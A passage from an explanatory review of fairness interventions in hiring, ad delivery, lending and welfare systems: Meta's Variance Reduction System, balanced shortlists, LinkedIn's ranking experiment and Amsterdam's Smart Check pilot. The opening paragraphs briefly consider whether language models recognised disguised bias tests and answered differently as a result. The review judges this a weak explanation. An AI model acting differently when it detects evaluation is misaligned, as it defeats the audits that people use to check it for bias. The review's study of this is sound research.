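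Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking estimates on candidates whose files differed in quality, and balanced names across the files. How often the models identified this disguised test as a fairness test depended on how they were asked. When choosing from the list, the models picked "fairness or demographic bias" for 70% of the disguised sets, but also for 74% of similar sets with no demographic contrast. When the models described the purpose in their own words, only 2% of their answers for the disguised sets mentioned fairness or bias, and none did for applications shown one at a time.

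The list probably prompted the models to mention being tested, so test awareness is a weak explanation for the null results. It remains possible, because a model may not mention everything that influences its answer. Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts might have produced larger gaps because they looked less like tests, but Karvonen and Marks did not measure whether the models recognized a test, and the prompts also differed in length, content and strictness.

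The large gaps and the null results come from different models given different prompts, so they don't contradict each other. Running the newer models on Karvonen and Marks's résumés, with and without the company description and the demand for the top 10%, could help show whether the models or the prompts explain the difference. If the gaps returned, the short prompts would explain the null results; otherwise, the newer models would be the more likely explanation. A vendor can run the same comparison on its own system, using the employer's full prompt and a realistic acceptance rate, and repeat it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

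## Whether fairer predictions lead to fairer decisions and outcomes

A hiring model usually produces a list of candidates, a recruiter picks people from it, and the firm then decides what to offer them. Lenders, advertisers and welfare offices work in similar steps. A fairness intervention normally changes one of the early steps, so its effect on people's lives depends on the later ones.

### How Meta adjusts who sees a housing advertisement

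Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department limits how far the audience for a housing advertisement may differ, by race and by gender, from the people who could have seen it. Take all the users who fit an advertiser's targeting. Let e be a group's share of all the ad views that these users received from any advertiser in the past 30 days, and let d be the group's share of the views of this one ad. The settlement's measure adds up the differences across groups and halves the total:

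variance = ½ Σ |e − d|.

"Variance" here means roughly the share of views that would have to move between groups to match the target, not the usual statistical measure. If men and women should each get half the views and men get 40%, the variance is 10%. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a gender variance of no more than 10%, and 81% must meet the same limit for race.

To comply, Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which changes bids. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an auction between the ads that target that user, and gives each one a score:

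total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

Meta generally chooses the bids itself, within each advertiser's budget. The new system adjusts the bid by multiplying it by a factor. Suppose an ad has a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 0.12, and it loses to a rival with 0.15. With a multiplier of 1.5, its total value is 0.17 and it wins. A machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid, using the latest variance reading and a numerical summary of the user that doesn't explicitly include race or gender.

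Meta could meet the settlement's targets without helping many people. The measure counts views, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a gender variance of zero. The targets also count every ad equally, so Meta could meet them without changing how it delivers its largest ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. Nobody has shown that Meta exploits either gap.

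### Running the same ad with and without the system

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, by Basileal Imana and three colleagues, tested the system from outside. Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, so the researchers could not run a housing ad without the label. Instead, they ran two copies of ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and labelled one copy of each as housing to switch the system on. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget, aimed at a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters split evenly by race and gender. Six ads, two attributes and three repetitions made 36 pairs.

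In all 18 pairs, the variance for race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The variance for gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads without the system, so there was less to correct.

The system achieved this reduction but, on average, also lowered the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, because with a fixed budget of $20, reaching a tenth fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. Advertisers pay that extra cost, and Meta doesn't tell them how the system changed their bids.

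Levelling down occurred among the six pairs for the hair product, which Meta's ordinary system showed disproportionately to Black users. In four pairs, the mitigation reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. If the same happened with a housing ad, the audience would become more balanced, but fewer people in both groups would hear about the home. Six pairs for one product are too few to establish how often this happens, but reach fell on average across all 36 pairs.

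Imana and colleagues also showed that a more balanced audience doesn't have to be smaller. They split the $20 into four budgets of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and compared this with a single ad under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in each group. Most advertisers couldn't do this because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta already estimates it from surnames and zip codes to measure variance.

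Meta has voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. The researchers ran the hair product ad under each label, with three audiences.

| Label on the ad | Share of views that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Credit or employment | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The estimated target was 42%, so the variance under the credit and employment labels was about 13–18%, well above the limit for housing. An employer that relied on Meta's announcement could easily assume its job ads got the same correction as housing ads.

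### Could the design have flattered the system?

The researchers couldn't see Meta's target for each ad, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of ads already under the system. This method is circular. If the system had wrongly pushed every ad towards an audience that was 30% Black, the estimated target would also have been 30%, and the variance would have looked close to zero.

As a separate check, the researchers uploaded their voter lists one group at a time and asked Meta how many accounts matched. Based on these counts, 43% of the people the ads could reach were Black, close to the estimated target of 42%. Meta's actual target counts ad views, not accounts, so the exact variances remain uncertain, but the fall in racial variance is probably real.

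The two copies of each ad also went to different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. The researchers drew the audiences at random, and chance differences between them are very unlikely to produce the same result in all 18 pairs. Such differences are a bigger concern for reach and cost, because competition from other advertisers could have differed between the two audiences and the averages are reported without margins of error. The measured effect would also include anything else that Meta does differently for ads with a housing label.

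### Why a balanced shortlist may add few women

Some technology firms try to hire more women by balancing the shortlist and leaving the final choice to a manager. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, show that this can achieve little even if the manager is unbiased.

Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for ten jobs, and the two groups are equally qualified. An algorithm ranks all 100, and each successive group of ten in the ranking contains seven men and three women. It shortlists 20 people, and the manager hires ten of them.

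| | Shortlist | Hires if the manager agrees with the ranking | Average hires if the manager's view is unrelated to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 overall | 14 men, 6 women | 7 men, 3 women | 7 men, 3 women |
| Top 10 of each sex | 10 men, 10 women | 7 men, 3 women | 5 men, 5 women |

The balanced shortlist adds four women, who rank between 21st and 40th overall. Real managers fall somewhere between two extremes. A manager who agrees with the algorithm prefers the top ten candidates, who are on the shortlist either way, and hires none of the four. A manager whose opinion is unrelated to the ranking gives everyone on the shortlist the same chance of being hired, so balancing the shortlist also balances the hires.

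In the model, each applicant has a screening score Q_S from the algorithm and a score Q_H from the manager. Both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, for men and women alike, and their correlation is θ. The manager's average score for people with a screening score of s is then

E[Q_H | Q_S = s] = θs.

In the example, the balanced shortlist takes the top seventh of the men and the top third of the women. The lowest-scoring man on it has a screening score of about 1.07, and the lowest-scoring woman has about 0.43. With θ = 1, the manager sees the same gap of 0.64 between them. With θ = 0.43, the expected gap is 0.27, and with θ = 0 it is zero.

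This could mislead a firm that checks for bias one stage at a time. If women make up half the shortlist but only 30% of the hires, the manager looks prejudiced, even though the whole drop was caused by the different cut-offs used for shortlisting.

### What hiring data suggest about the size of the problem

The researchers had records of 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. A typical job attracted 233 applicants, of whom 36 passed the first screening and seven passed the first interview. The records contained decisions but no scores, so the researchers trained one language model to predict the screeners' decisions from résumés and job descriptions, and another to predict the managers' decisions. They used the predictions as scores. The average correlation was 0.43. They then simulated a balanced shortlist for jobs where women were in the minority.

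| Type of job | Correlation θ | Women among applicants | Women on shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 0.45 | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Finance and accounting | 0.49 | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Legal and PR | 0.35 | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| Human resources | 0.40 | 41% | 50% | 46% |
| All jobs | 0.43 | 31% | 50% | 41% |

About half of the increase on the shortlist remained after the next stage. A rise from 31% to 41% would be substantial if it happened in practice, though Parasurama and Ipeirotis call it a modest improvement.

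The paper attributes the differences between job types mainly to the correlation, but the table only weakly supports this. Finance and legal jobs start with the same share of women, yet finance ends with slightly more despite its higher correlation. Engineering ends with the smallest share of women because it starts with the smallest, and it gains the most, 13 points. Across 254 individual jobs, a higher correlation did go with a lower share of women among finalists under the balanced shortlist, but that share was an estimate, so this is not a test against real hires.

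The correlation is probably too high as well. Both language models use the same résumé, whereas a real manager also learns things in the interview that aren't in the résumé, so the models' predictions will tend to agree more than a screener and an interviewer do. However, errors in the predictions lower the correlation, and the model of managers' decisions was fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.68. If real managers agree less with the screening, a balanced shortlist would help more than the simulation suggests.

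### Choosing candidates the manager would otherwise miss

Their remedy is to make the algorithm less like the manager. Firms often train screening tools on past human decisions, which makes the tools repeat the same judgement. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prefer a tool that predicts job performance from information the manager doesn't consider. Apart from diversity, this helps because two independent assessments of a candidate usually contain more information than the same assessment twice. In their model, with the accuracy of the algorithm and the manager held fixed, the average quality of hires is highest when θ is zero.

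The version they tested directly shortlists equal numbers of men and women, while keeping the predicted manager scores of the two halves as similar as possible. Of the seven methods they compared in simulations, it led to the most women being hired, with a small loss of quality. That loss is hard to judge because the records contain no measure of job performance, so the researchers had to generate artificial performance data. Equalised odds barely changed the share of women because the screening model's error rates were already similar for both sexes.

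Both kinds of balanced shortlist treat otherwise identical men and women differently. In the example, a candidate in the top quarter would make the shortlist as a woman but not as a man, and a name-swap test that also changed the recorded sex would detect this. The remedy could increase the difference in treatment, because matching the two halves may exclude men whom the manager would have ranked first. An employer that wants to hire more women might accept this, but it couldn't also claim to have removed the effect of sex on screening.

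### How people choose from a balanced list

The shortlist model assumes an unbiased manager who judges people the same way whatever the mix of candidates. An earlier experiment, *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), tested how people actually choose. More than 4,900 people recruited online each saw eight fictional candidates for one of 14 occupations and picked four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned the candidates' sex at random, so the men and women were equally qualified on average. Random assignment removes the mechanism in the shortlist model and leaves only people's preferences.

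When half the candidates were women, an unbiased participant would recommend two women on average. In ten of the 14 occupations, including plumbing and software engineering, the choices did not differ significantly from that average. In the other four, women received 60% of the recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% for nannies, but 45% for dermatologists and 47% for urologists.

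Changing the mix of candidates didn't remove the strongest preferences. Participants favoured female obstetrician-gynaecologists whether women made up a quarter, half or three-quarters of the list, largely because of female participants' choices. In some other occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out in the total, so a firm where one sex does most of the hiring could have a bias that doesn't appear in the average.

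Peng and colleagues go somewhat beyond their evidence when they describe balanced lists as an effective mitigation for many occupations. With 100 participants per list, each estimate has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed small preferences. The participants were helping an imaginary friend, so they also had less at stake than an employer would. And a balanced list of plumbers is hard to produce when, by their figures, 3.5% of plumbers are women.

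Incentives can also undo the effect of a balanced shortlist. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023), an earlier version of the shortlist study, describes how Facebook gave recruiters an extra point for each hire who added to the company's diversity, but gave no such reward to the managers who made the final decisions. Many of the recruiters' candidates didn't receive an offer, and many recruiters eventually went back to their old methods. An algorithm would keep applying the policy, but managers with the same incentives would still decide whom to hire.

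### Equal approval rates and unequal loans

Even the final yes or no may leave out much of what matters to the person. Two borrowers can both get a loan, but one may get a smaller sum or less time to repay it. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) treats these terms as the bank's decisions, whereas most fairness studies treat them as facts about the applicant.

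The researchers fit a causal model to past loans and use the same three steps as counterfactual fairness. For each woman, the model predicts the terms she would have received as a man. It then predicts whether her outcome would differ under those terms, with everything else about her unchanged. To isolate the direct effect of gender on the terms, they repeat this with income and other recorded characteristics held fixed.

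In mortgage data from New York for 2017, women would have received a median of about $29,000 more if the bank had treated them as men, of which about $7,000 was a direct effect. The larger loans would have turned about 2% of the women's failed applications into successes and 0.4% of the successful ones into failures. There was no significant difference between men and women in how often the bank and the applicant agreed on a loan, so an auditor who compared only those rates would have missed the gap in loan size.

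Those records don't include repayment, so the researchers used two other datasets. In the German Credit data, 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid on the terms predicted for women, and 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. If 30 of every 100 men default, those terms would prevent about 2.4 defaults and cause 0.7, a net reduction of 1.7. Women tended to get smaller and shorter loans. By these estimates, the larger loans harmed some men, even though the difference looks like discrimination against women.

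Borrowers have interests besides avoiding default. A woman who couldn't borrow enough to start a business may have lost more than a man who fell behind on a larger loan, yet she would appear as a success in repayment records.

Majumdar and colleagues propose giving men the terms predicted for women, which include smaller loans. In the German data, this reduced men's expected interest payments by 21% and the bank's expected loss from a default by 19%, which they present as a benefit to both sides. But some of the improvement comes simply from lending less, since a smaller loan accrues less interest and leaves the bank less to lose. The proposal also levels down loan size, because it shrinks men's loans without enlarging women's.

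These findings assume that the records contain every important confounder and that the bank chose the terms. But applicants normally ask for a particular sum, so if women in New York were buying cheaper homes, part of the $29,000 would reflect what they asked for. Unrecorded wishes could distort the audit of the MUSE job recommender in a similar way. The mortgage data show similar approval rates with different loan sizes, and the other data show that terms could affect repayment, but no single dataset in the study shows both.

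### How far field evaluations follow people

Evaluations of three mitigations in live use did not measure final outcomes, such as whether people got a home, a job or the right benefit. The Meta study measured who saw an ad, a LinkedIn experiment counted recruiters' messages, and Amsterdam recorded whom its welfare model wrongly flagged. The Colorado and New York City trials described earlier did measure final outcomes, but neither established that a gap between groups had changed.

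A LinkedIn experiment probably came closest to being able to answer this question. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) reports the three-week experiment, run in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users of LinkedIn's recruiting tool. A random half saw search results reordered so that the gender mix near the top matched that of all candidates who met the search criteria. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted changed by no more than about 1%, and the changes were not statistically significant.

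LinkedIn took this as a sign that the new ranking didn't harm its business and extended it to all users. The published results don't include how many of the messages went to women. If recruiters sent 1,000 messages both before and after the change, the number sent to women could have risen from 300 to 400, or it could have stayed at 300 because recruiters scrolled past the additional women and wrote to the same people as before. LinkedIn estimated candidates' gender mix for every search and recorded the messages, so it could presumably have checked which happened using the same experiment.

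Amsterdam tested a bias-mitigated model, Smart Check, on new welfare applications. The city wanted it to decide which applications needed investigation, which can lead to requests for bank statements and home visits. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out nationality, gender and age.

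The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. In a first test, which had no consequences for applicants, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to past applications from people with a Western nationality that deserved investigation and to those from people with a non-Western nationality that did not, and less weight to the rest. On the test data, this nearly closed the gap.

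From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. According to an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, reversing the earlier bias. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, but they did not find problems at a noticeably higher rate. The city abandoned the model that November.

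The pilot doesn't establish that the reweighting overcorrected. The applicants were different from those in the first test, and the analysis gives no margins of error for the gaps. The model had also learned from files in which more than half the cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Running both versions of the model on the pilot's applications would help settle whether the reweighting overcorrected.

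The pilot also doesn't show that the model was less fair than the caseworkers it replaced. An earlier check by the city found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others. The model's errors in the pilot leaned in the same directions, but because it had taken over every application, there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare them with. Leaving a random share of applications with the caseworkers would have provided that comparison.
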